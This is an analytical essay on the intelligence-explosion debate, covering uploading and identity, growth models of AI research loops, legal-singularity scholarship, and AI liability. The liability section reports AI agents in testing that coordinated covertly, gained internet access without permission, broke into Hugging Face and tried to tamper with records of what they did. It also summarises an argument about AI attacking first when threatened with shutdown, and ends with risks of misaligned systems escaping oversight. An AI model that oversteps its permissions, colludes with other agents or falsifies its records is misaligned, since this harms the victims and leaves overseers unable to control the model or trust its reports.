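- On the deflationary view, there is no deep fact to discover. There are only various kinds of continuity, which people may value more or less.

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. Asked about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. That case is similar to uploading, which the survey did not cover.

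Chalmers finds suggestive arguments both for and against the view that a person would survive uploading. If technicians upload Dave without harming his brain, the biological Dave still seems to be Dave and the digital one a copy. Destroying the brain would not seem to turn the copy into the original. But if they instead replace 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months, no single replacement seems enough to kill him, so he seems to survive as a complete upload. Chalmers leans towards optimism about both methods but is much more confident in the gradual one, because Dave's stream of consciousness need never break.

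The symposium's philosophers disagreed about whether a person could survive uploading. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted it, partly because the person would have to jump from one place to another without crossing the space between. Chalmers answered that a university can do the same when it is moved to another town by decree. Barry Dainton thought a person could survive gradual uploading but not the sudden, destructive kind. The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further and questioned whether people have any reason to feel special concern for their future selves.

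These views already matter to anyone deciding whether to pay a company to freeze their brain after death, in the hope that later technology will revive or upload them. Even someone sure that an upload would be the same person has to judge how long the wait will be. *Against the singularity hypothesis* notes that the slower machine intelligence grows, the more likely it is that the preservation will fail or the company will go out of business before then.

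## What would make economic growth explode?

Economists can use data to study how much existing knowledge helps researchers discover more. This is similar to a question Chalmers did not measure, whether a better designer builds a proportionately better successor. The economists' answer matters for the singularity because, in most theories of long-run growth, rising living standards come from new ideas.

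Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the singularity as a period of economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. In *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), the Chinese translation of a journal article, Charles Jones (2026) writes that US output per person has grown by an average of about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, doubling every 35 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry. Amodei expects about 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks 30 per cent or more is possible, which would double the economy in under three years.

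A forecast of "explosive growth" may refer to a high growth rate, a rising one, or both. Economists who write about a singularity usually mean that the rate itself keeps rising. Growth at a constant 30 per cent a year would transform the world, but it would still be exponential. An economy could also accelerate from 2 per cent growth a year to 3 over a century without most people noticing.

### The idea-production function

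Let A be the stock of useful knowledge, which economists measure by how productive it makes people, and let L be the amount of research labour. In 1995 Jones proposed a model of how the two produce new knowledge. Leaving out a constant, it is:

dA/dt = A^φ L^λ

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. Old discoveries can make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biologists, which raises φ. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers φ and can make it negative.

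Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, A^(φ−1) L^λ. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates. Growth then stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If L grows at rate n, the steady growth rate of knowledge is λn/(1 − φ). With λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and 2 per cent more researchers each year, knowledge grows by 3 per cent a year.

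AI could change this by making research labour depend on knowledge. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and its researchers find a way to run an AI researcher on half the computing power. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. If L grows in proportion to A in this way, the equation becomes, apart from a constant:

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

This is the general growth equation with φ + λ as its exponent, so growth is explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the exponent is 1.25, and knowledge that starts growing at 5 per cent a year reaches infinity after 80 years. If λ is 0.4 instead, the exponent is 0.9, and the growth rate keeps falling even though machines do all the research.

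Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

People may once have been part of a similar loop. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas about farming. The physicist Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbolic formula to the population growth of that period. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AIs that do research would restore it, because a company with more money could run more of them.

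### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. Economists call λ/(1 − φ) the return to research. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate it from historical records.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues collected such records in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in crops and medicine, and in the US economy as a whole it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 per cent a year.

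These results are strong evidence that φ is below 1, but they do not settle whether φ + λ is below 1. Transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, so the return to research was about 5, far above the threshold. For the whole US economy, the estimates imply a return of about a third. Research productivity fell at a similar speed in both cases, but growth in a loop with the economy's return would slow down, while growth in one with the chip industry's return would explode if better chips increased research effort in proportion. Better chips did not have that effect, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not add as much research effort as doubling the number of chip designers.

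*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work done rises fast enough. Neither Bloom's findings nor Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find rules this out.

For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They assume that research effort has also roughly tripled each year. Together, these figures give a return to research of about 1, which is the borderline value.

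### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the economy as a whole. His argument depends more on how easily cheap computing can replace everything else than on how researchers find ideas.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly firms shift towards an input when it becomes cheaper. If the elasticity between machines and labour is above 1, firms use so many more machines as they get cheaper that machines' share of total income rises. Eventually labour hardly limits production, and since an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise people, growth can take off. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the scarce input and holds back growth however cheap machines get. The same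 reasoning applies to consumers: information goods can drive growth in the wider economy only if people spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper.

Nordhaus turned this into several tests using US data. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be accelerating, capital should be growing ever faster relative to output and taking a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had been rising, but so slowly that, at those rates, a singularity was still about a century or more away.

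More recent productivity figures support the same conclusion. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. But a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, rose only 0.2 per cent over the year. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, growth was about 3 per cent. One year's adjusted figure is too noisy to establish a trend, but it does rule out a large surge already in the national accounts.

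The tests are better at detecting an acceleration under way than at ruling out a later one. Nordhaus's data come from before companies had language models that could write code, and he extrapolated past trends, which works badly if the elasticity of substitution itself changes. A machine that can only calculate replaces few workers, but one that can also write, plan and use other software might replace many more.

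### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, is the usual source for the argument that a few unautomated tasks could hold back an entire economy. Suppose that output is the harmonic mean of two equally weighted tasks, x and y:

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

Productivity in both tasks starts at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes x infinite, 1/x falls to zero, but output only doubles to 2 because y is still 1.

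The result depends on the type of mean, which represents how well one task can substitute for the other. The table shows output as x rises while y stays at 1.

| Productivity of x | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |

The elasticity of substitution is one half with the harmonic mean and 1 with the geometric mean. With the ordinary average, the tasks are perfect substitutes, so more of x can always make up for a lack of y. The bottleneck argument so holds only if the elasticity is below 1, as it plainly is for some tasks. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of clinical trials in his interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. AI might invent any number of cancer drugs,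 but each would still need years of trials and regulatory approval.

Under the same formula, once x is nine times as productive as y, only 10 per cent of spending goes on x, because it has become cheap and people need only so much of it. Economists call this shift of spending towards tasks that are hard to automate the Baumol effect. *AI anxiety*, from Faster, Please!, predicts that the shift will favour health care, education and in-person experiences. It adds that richer people may work fewer hours, which would also hold down measured growth.

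The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) applies the argument to Britain and the United States. Manufacturing and professions such as law and banking make up about 20 per cent of each economy, so if AI doubled productivity there, total output would rise by only 20 per cent. If the sectors are weak links, the rise would be smaller. A harmonic mean with weights of 20 and 80 per cent gives 11 per cent.

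But bottlenecks can shrink. In the harmonic example, if people do half of all tasks and machines are infinitely productive at the rest, output can reach 2. The ceiling rises to 4 when people do a quarter of the tasks, and to 8 when they do an eighth. If automation keeps halving the share of tasks left to people at regular intervals, output grows exponentially at a steady rate. Aghion and his co-authors used a model of this kind to explain how more than a century of automation could have left the growth rate almost unchanged. The ceiling disappears only when machines can do every task, and the argument gives no way to predict when that will happen.

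Jones still broadly holds this view. He thinks weak links will slow the effects of AI without cancelling them, and that over several decades growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if machines take over nearly all of the weak links. Anthropic contacted him about a job when the article was already in proof, and he joined the company in June 2026, on leave from Stanford.

### How strong is the AI research loop?

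Three attempts to judge the strength of the loop appeared in the autumn of 2026, all of them sceptical about an explosion in the near future. Cunningham and eight other economists published the most detailed. They did not assume that research labour grows in proportion to knowledge, but broke the loop into three links that researchers can measure:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1
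- the rise in AI's abilities when its algorithms become more efficient
- the rise in research effort when those abilities improve

Ability here means a model's score on the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by the effect of extra computing power, tripling efficiency should raise that score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly triple the effective research effort with no more people or chips, or add about 15 per cent per point. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates by itself, and if it adds less, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

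Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

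The same formula shows how much depends on it. The last column of the table below gives the loop's strength as a fraction of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

The lower two gains, 1.4 and 2, are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026. Anthropic's staff later reported the twelvefold gain for their best internal model. That model presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even if the staff were right, the gain per point would be lower than in the table.

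Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more pessimistic. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. Cunningham's central figures imply a factor of a little under two, but with the METR survey's gains it is between 3.6 and 7.3, much closer to Naam's range. A large part of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from different beliefs about how much AI helps researchers now.

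Naam doubts that it helps as much as benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's records of its own research tasks show that its models, working without human help, completed only 86 per cent of tasks lasting under 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas a rule of thumb based on benchmarks predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol would do so on tasks of about four hours. This gap is good evidence that real research is harder than benchmark tasks. July's results were also no better than the average for the first seven months of the year, but that is less telling, since researchers may hand over harder work as the models get better, which would keep the success rate flat.

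Naam's second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is about what amounts to the exponent λ. An AI company can run many copies of a model at once, and forecasts of an explosion often assume that this would make research much faster. Naam finds that extra agents help solve many problems quickly but do little, and sometimes almost nothing, to make harder problems solvable. If so, λ is low for the hardest research, and the loop is weaker than one would expect from the number of AI researchers. He admits that few experiments have addressed the question.

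Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Garicano and the economist Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This updates Bloom's finding for AI. As with Bloom's finding, rising costs show that φ is below 1 but not that φ + λ is. Garicano and Imas treat their result as lowering the probability of an explosion, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

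### Replies to the sceptics

The best reply uses a similar model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) divides AI's contribution to research into two parts. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency gets more research out of each unit of computing power on the tasks already automated. Both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, research is limited by the tasks that only people can do, and if only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

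Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably rising fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, and that efficiency is rising at about the minimum rate needed. He ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and the acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

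Cunningham's result is just as sensitive to it. In one estimate they cite, which covers every stage of building a model, efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent a point to about 7, and the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. The 9 per cent figure is also an average since February 2025, and they think the most recent points are worth more than the earlier ones. Naam therefore looks too confident in a factor of five to ten, and so does anyone who claims that the loop is already running by itself.

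Efficiency estimates may also overstate what better algorithms can achieve without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a company that stopped buying chips would gain much less from its next advances than it would if past trends continued, even if AI found them quickly. Automated researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so the supply of chips could limit their progress, as the supply of human judgement limits research now.

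The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects a more abrupt change. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within about three years, because in both fields people can check the answers and give the models endless practice. Once AI matches the best human researchers, each copy would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. That would be a huge one-time gain in L. With λ at 0.5, discoveries would come about seven times as fast, but whether the pace then keeps rising still depends on φ + λ. Patel's comparison with mathematics is therefore a reason to expect a large jump, perhaps soon, but not evidence of endless acceleration.

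A jump might also end quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. The larger group of economists adds that AI may speed up some parts of model-building more than others. If two necessary processes each use computing power and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost. They call the result a "growth spurt". During a spurt, the company's records would look much like the early part of an intelligence explosion.

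Even a loop strong enough to keep accelerating may not reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that reaching it is harder than recent economic models suggest, and that these models neglect the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. If each round took six months and squared the previous level of ability, from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, ability would rise faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. It could reach infinity only if the rounds kept getting shorter. Economic models usually treat improvement as continuous, which leaves out the months a company needs to train and test each AI model.

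### From AI progress to economic growth

These estimates do not forecast growth in the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The research loop requires only narrow abilities, so AI could keep improving at AI research, coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while the rest of the economy grew at nearly its usual pace.

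Robin Hanson illustrates this in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, an essay on Overcoming Bias, with a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. The country would not get rich, because the world wants only so much of that advice. Hanson doubts that super-skilled AI mathematicians and programmers would easily learn most other jobs. He also notes that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. But that expectation holds only if demand for software grows by more than its price falls and companies need people to meet the extra demand. If AI does the additional work itself, programmers' total pay could stay flat or fall while output rises.

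Cunningham and colleagues cite more direct evidence that the wider economy has changed little so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Imas, who has since joined Google DeepMind, suggests that this is partly because firms, not single agents, transform economies. AI agents would have to become good at working together as well as at individual skills, and most benchmarks do not measure how well they work together.

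Moll and Imas believe AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a much more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least double the historical rate. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their position is consistent with Imas's doubts about an intelligence explosion, because heavy spending can drive rapid progress even when the research loop is too weak to sustain itself.

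Anthropic's economic scenarios cover a similar range. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) reports their annual growth rates as 2.4 per cent in the modest case, 5.4 per cent in the substantial case and 15.4 per cent in the extreme case, which also has 12 per cent unemployment. It criticises such studies for focusing on how much more people could produce and rarely addressing what the extra output would be for. An economy grows by meeting people's needs and wants, so producing things more cheaply adds little to growth if people already have enough of them.

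Noah Smith, writing in Noahpinion, doubts that steadily improving AI would produce steadily faster growth. In his account, a technology such as electrification spreads through an industry once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. The industry's productivity then rises quickly for a while and levels off. AI might bring many of these bursts in different industries, and national growth would then depend on how many overlap.

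Economic growth can also strengthen the research loop. If AI makes companies richer, they can buy more chips and data, which lead to better AI and still higher output. In Cunningham's extended model, the contributions of these loops add up, so a research loop at 0.56 of the strength needed for an explosion could still contribute to one if the economic loops supplied the other 0.44. Nobody has good estimates of how strong the economic loops are. These loops would probably be slower than the research loop, because customers have to adopt the new AI and manufacturers have to build the chips. Individual companies already use AI revenue to buy computing power, but most of the industry's spending still comes from investors who expect much larger revenues later.

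## What does legal scholarship ask about a singularity?

Legal scholars mostly use the word "singularity" to mean a "legal singularity", a hypothesised state in which computation removes almost all uncertainty about what the law requires. This state does not depend on machines that improve themselves or outthink people. A separate body of legal work covers AI that acts without human supervision, or that changes faster than legislatures can respond. This work seldom uses the word "singularity", though it is much closer to what Good and Vinge had in mind.

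### Alarie's complete law

The phrase "legal singularity" goes back to *The Path of the Law* (2016) by Benjamin Alarie, a professor of business law at the University of Toronto. He started from an 1897 remark by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". Alarie thought that future was arriving because far more data had become available and machine learning could find patterns in it.

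Alarie and his colleague Abdi Aidid developed the idea in their 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. Their slides for a talk, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, quote Holmes's definition of law as prophecies of what the courts will do. By that definition, predicting court decisions more accurately means knowing the law better.

According to the summary by Markou (2026) in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, the book starts from the problem that uncertainty in today's law makes legal advice unaffordable for ordinary people and lets powerful parties exploit the doubt. It argues that better prediction would let people know their legal position before they act. Eventually the law would reach "functional completeness", in which practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer.

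Lawmakers now have to choose between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Alarie (2018), in *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1*, notes that rules are hard to follow because they are intricate, and standards because they are vague. Computers might avoid both problems by issuing "microdirectives", such as a speed limit calculated for one driver's experience. The law as a whole would become far too complicated for anyone to read, but each driver would see only one number.

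### Employee or contractor?

American tax law treats employees and independent contractors differently but has no formula for telling them apart. The tax authority lists 20 factors, such as who controls the schedule, and their importance varies from case to case. According to *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, such vague tests help employers, who can choose the label and leave the worker to challenge it in court.

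Alarie tested a prediction program on the case of Juan Ramirez, a radio host in Texas. In 2005 Ramirez found his own advertising sponsors and earned $82,000 by promoting their products. He declared the money as freelance income, but the tax authority said he had earned it as an employee of Univision, the network that owned his station. The program gave a 95 per cent probability that a court would call him a contractor, as the Tax Court had.

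Alarie then changed the facts. If Univision had decided when and where Ramirez met sponsors and had demanded weekly reports, the probability would have fallen to 66 per cent. If it had also picked the sponsors, the program would have predicted, with 68 per cent confidence, that he was an employee.

Alarie and Gardhouse (2021) did the same for Uber drivers in California, using 361 federal tax cases decided since 1927. The table gives the program's estimates of the probability that a court would find a driver to be an employee for federal tax purposes.

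| Terms of work | Part-time, also drives for rivals | Full-time, only for Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Contract before 2020 | 40% | 69% |
| Freer contract of January 2020, fully used | 17% | 31% |
| The same, plus minimum pay and expenses | 33% | 51% |
| The same, plus health benefits | 65% | 79% |

The last two rows reflect Proposition 22, a California measure that Uber spent millions to support. It lets the company treat drivers as contractors under state employment law if it gives them certain benefits. The table suggests that those benefits make the drivers look more like employees under federal tax law. A lawyer might have guessed the direction of this effect but would have found it hard to estimate its size.

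Alarie and Gardhouse report that the program agrees with the courts in 97 per cent of the cases in its database, but a program can match cases it has learned from better than it predicts new ones. In *Determining Worker Type from Legal Text Data Using Machine Learning*, academic researchers working on a similar question reached 91.5 per cent with a neural network. Both figures are far better than always guessing "employee", which would be right in about 51 per cent of Alarie and Gardhouse's cases.

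Even an accurate program may leave the law incomplete. *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?* (Alschner, 2024), a review of the book, distinguishes "soft" predictability, which is a probability, from "hard" predictability, which is certainty. Lawyers already offer the soft kind, and machine learning can only offer more of it. A full-time driver who learns that she has a 51 per cent chance of being an employee still doesn't know whether she is one.

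She could be certain only if someone with legal authority turned the prediction into a rule. The tax authority could promise to accept the program's answer, for example. She would then know she was an employee, but only because of the promise. By the program's estimate, a judge might have decided the other way almost half the time.

### Can past cases settle future ones?

A court can change the law with one decision. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whom Markou quotes, points out that a new precedent can supersede old ones, whereas new data in machine learning "adds to, but does not overrule" what a model has learned. If a higher court replaced the 20-factor test, lawyers would stop relying on many of the earlier cases, but the new judgment would be just one of 362 cases in Alarie and Gardhouse's database.

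Such a change had already happened in California. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court adopted a test under which a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the work falls outside its usual business. Earlier California cases would have given a program trained on them little basis for predicting this test. Two years later Proposition 22 changed the legal status of app-based drivers again.

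Developers of a program that predicts court decisions can remove outdated cases from its data or give new ones more weight. But they would first have to decide which old cases a new judgment had overruled, and how far, which is the kind of question lawyers argue about. If the program succeeded and people settled their disputes by its predictions, fewer cases could reach the courts, and it would have fewer new decisions to learn from.

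Markou and the Cambridge law professor Simon Deakin describe the same limit by distinguishing two parts of legal reasoning. One is the correction of past errors through appeals and repeated litigation, which machine learning can imitate. The other is the stretching of old concepts to cover unforeseen situations, in which judges sometimes break with precedent while claiming to apply it. Markou thinks no amount of skill at correcting errors gives a machine the ability to stretch concepts. This seems too strong as a claim about all AI, because language models, which the 2023 book hardly discusses, can propose new readings of old concepts. But they cannot give those readings authority, and a model that predicts how courts have ruled cannot determine how they should rule next.

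Other critics think that some uncertainty is worth keeping. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argues that legal certainty depends on people being able to contest what a rule means and then get a decision that settles the matter. Weber (2019), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, accepts that a perfectly predictable system would be more efficient in a narrow sense, but fears that it would lose two things that make law legitimate: predictability as a check on arbitrary power, and universality, which binds people together under common rules rather than, say, speed limits set for individual drivers.

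Aidid and Alarie reply that their critics are defending a legal system that does not exist. They argue that citizens, jurors and even lawyers already struggle to find out what the law is, and that the law is already personalised, since standards of care and tax rules depend on a person's circumstances. Some critics praise legal reasoning as a form of experiment. Aidid and Alarie answer that it experiments with litigants' lives, liberty and property, and they cite studies in which the errors of American federal courts fall most heavily on women and people of colour. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)* adds that computational law works from established rules and facts, as ordinary legal reasoning does, and can reduce uncertainty without replacing human judgement. Blue J is Alarie's company and sells prediction software, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

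These replies are strong arguments against the view that the present system is predictable or fair, but weaker arguments for replacing it with prediction. Markou grants that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but argues that computational law would move discretion to the people who choose the data, categories and thresholds, whom the public cannot easily challenge. In the Uber table, for example, Alarie and Gardhouse combined six contractual freedoms into one category, "own driving business", and assumed that part-time drivers also work for rivals. Both choices are reasonable, but if such a system replaced the courts, the people making these choices would be deciding the law.

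Markou also cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income data to demand repayments from people on welfare. The demands were unlawful, and many people had to disprove debts they had never owed. The case shows what can happen when officials act on a calculation before anyone has had a chance to dispute it. But Robodebt used crude arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about how accurate a good model would be.

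Prediction therefore looks useful for advising people, particularly those who cannot afford a lawyer, and for showing governments where their rules are unclear. Alschner suggests that AI may do more good by describing the law than by forecasting judgments. A complete law would need much more than prediction, because people would have to agree on how to resolve disputes that have not yet arisen.

### Liability when nobody gave the order

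In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Such a break-in would normally lead to a lawsuit. The paper reports that OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and gained internet access without permission. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

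Criminal laws that require intent are hard to apply to the break-in, because a court would look for a person who meant to do it and no employee ordered it. Civil law is more flexible. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face could try to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses. The court would consider whether a careful developer would have contained the agents better, regardless of what the agents intended. This becomes harder to judge as AI takes over more of the work, because there are fewer human decisions to examine and no settled practice to compare them with.

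Strict liability avoids that inquiry. A company that blasts rock in a city may have to pay for the damage however careful it was, and the American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the development of advanced AI in a similar way. But compensation of any kind fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. A company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could cover at most 5 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still can. The weak point of the scheme is that courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

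The European Union has moved part of the way towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. Courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI was using the agents internally. The European Commission dropped a separate AI liability proposal in 2025.

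Some scholars would hold the AI itself legally responsible. Legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that does not require being human. A company, for example, can own property, make contracts and appear in court. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Many AI researchers and lawyers objected, with good practical reason, and the Commission did not take up the idea. A machine without assets cannot compensate anyone, and victims may end up worse off if its maker can shift liability to the machine.

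Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, support limited personhood for a different reason. If a future AI system has goals that conflict with people's, and humans may switch it off whenever they like, it has little to lose by attacking first. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would gain more from trade than from conflict. Salib and Goldstein argue from human safety and set aside whether AI morally deserves rights. Their argument also depends on a rough balance of power, since an AI strong enough to take what it wanted would not need legal rights to get it.

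A less radical proposal would give AI duties but not rights. In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Christoph Winter and two co-authors argue that developers should build agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. They worry that officials might replace the human staff they now depend on, some of whom would refuse such orders, with machines that never would. A law-following agent would have to predict what the law requires before it acts. Even if it knew the exact odds that a court would find an action lawful, say 51 per cent, it would still need a rule about how much legal risk to take.

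### Writing rules in advance

Legislation is slow compared with AI development. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

A general standard such as reasonable care can cover new technology without amendment, but courts usually apply it only after someone has suffered harm. A precise threshold can apply before harm occurs, but it goes out of date quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act lets the European Commission update this threshold without new legislation.

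Neither approach would work at the speed of AI research that Chan and colleagues consider possible. If research became ten times as fast, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and ten years' progress would occur during a year-long public consultation. They therefore want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges.

### The September 2026 paper

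Most of the paper's 22 authors are computer scientists, and only a few are legal or policy specialists. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning. Company researchers may overestimate how quickly their own products will improve, but some of them support closer government oversight of their employers, which lends them some credibility.

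Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on the software loop, in which better models enlarge the effective research workforce.

They estimate that workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so that is enough for 20 million such tasks. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

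So many researchers would set off an explosion only if the return to research, the ratio from Jones's model, exceeded 1. The estimates used for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Two of the three estimates have margins of error that include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The timetable also uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their discoveries by 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the frictions, and duplication pushes λ below 1. With their other figures, a λ of 1 or less would leave no acceleration. They acknowledge that growth in computing power over the same period probably raised the estimates, because some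 of its effects may look like the effects of research. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training, could make the estimates too low.

They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on the remaining obstacles. An explosion driven by software alone may be impossible if experiments need more computing power as models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. There is no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow the process. They think gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years, but do not forecast it.

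Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. Threats could develop faster than defences. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines. Humans could also lose the opportunity and the expertise to oversee research, so a misaligned system might corrupt its successors. Finally, a government or company with a large lead could escape the checks that others place on it. The researchers accept that AI might become superhuman only in narrow fields, that physical experiments could slow its effects, and that it could also speed up safety research.

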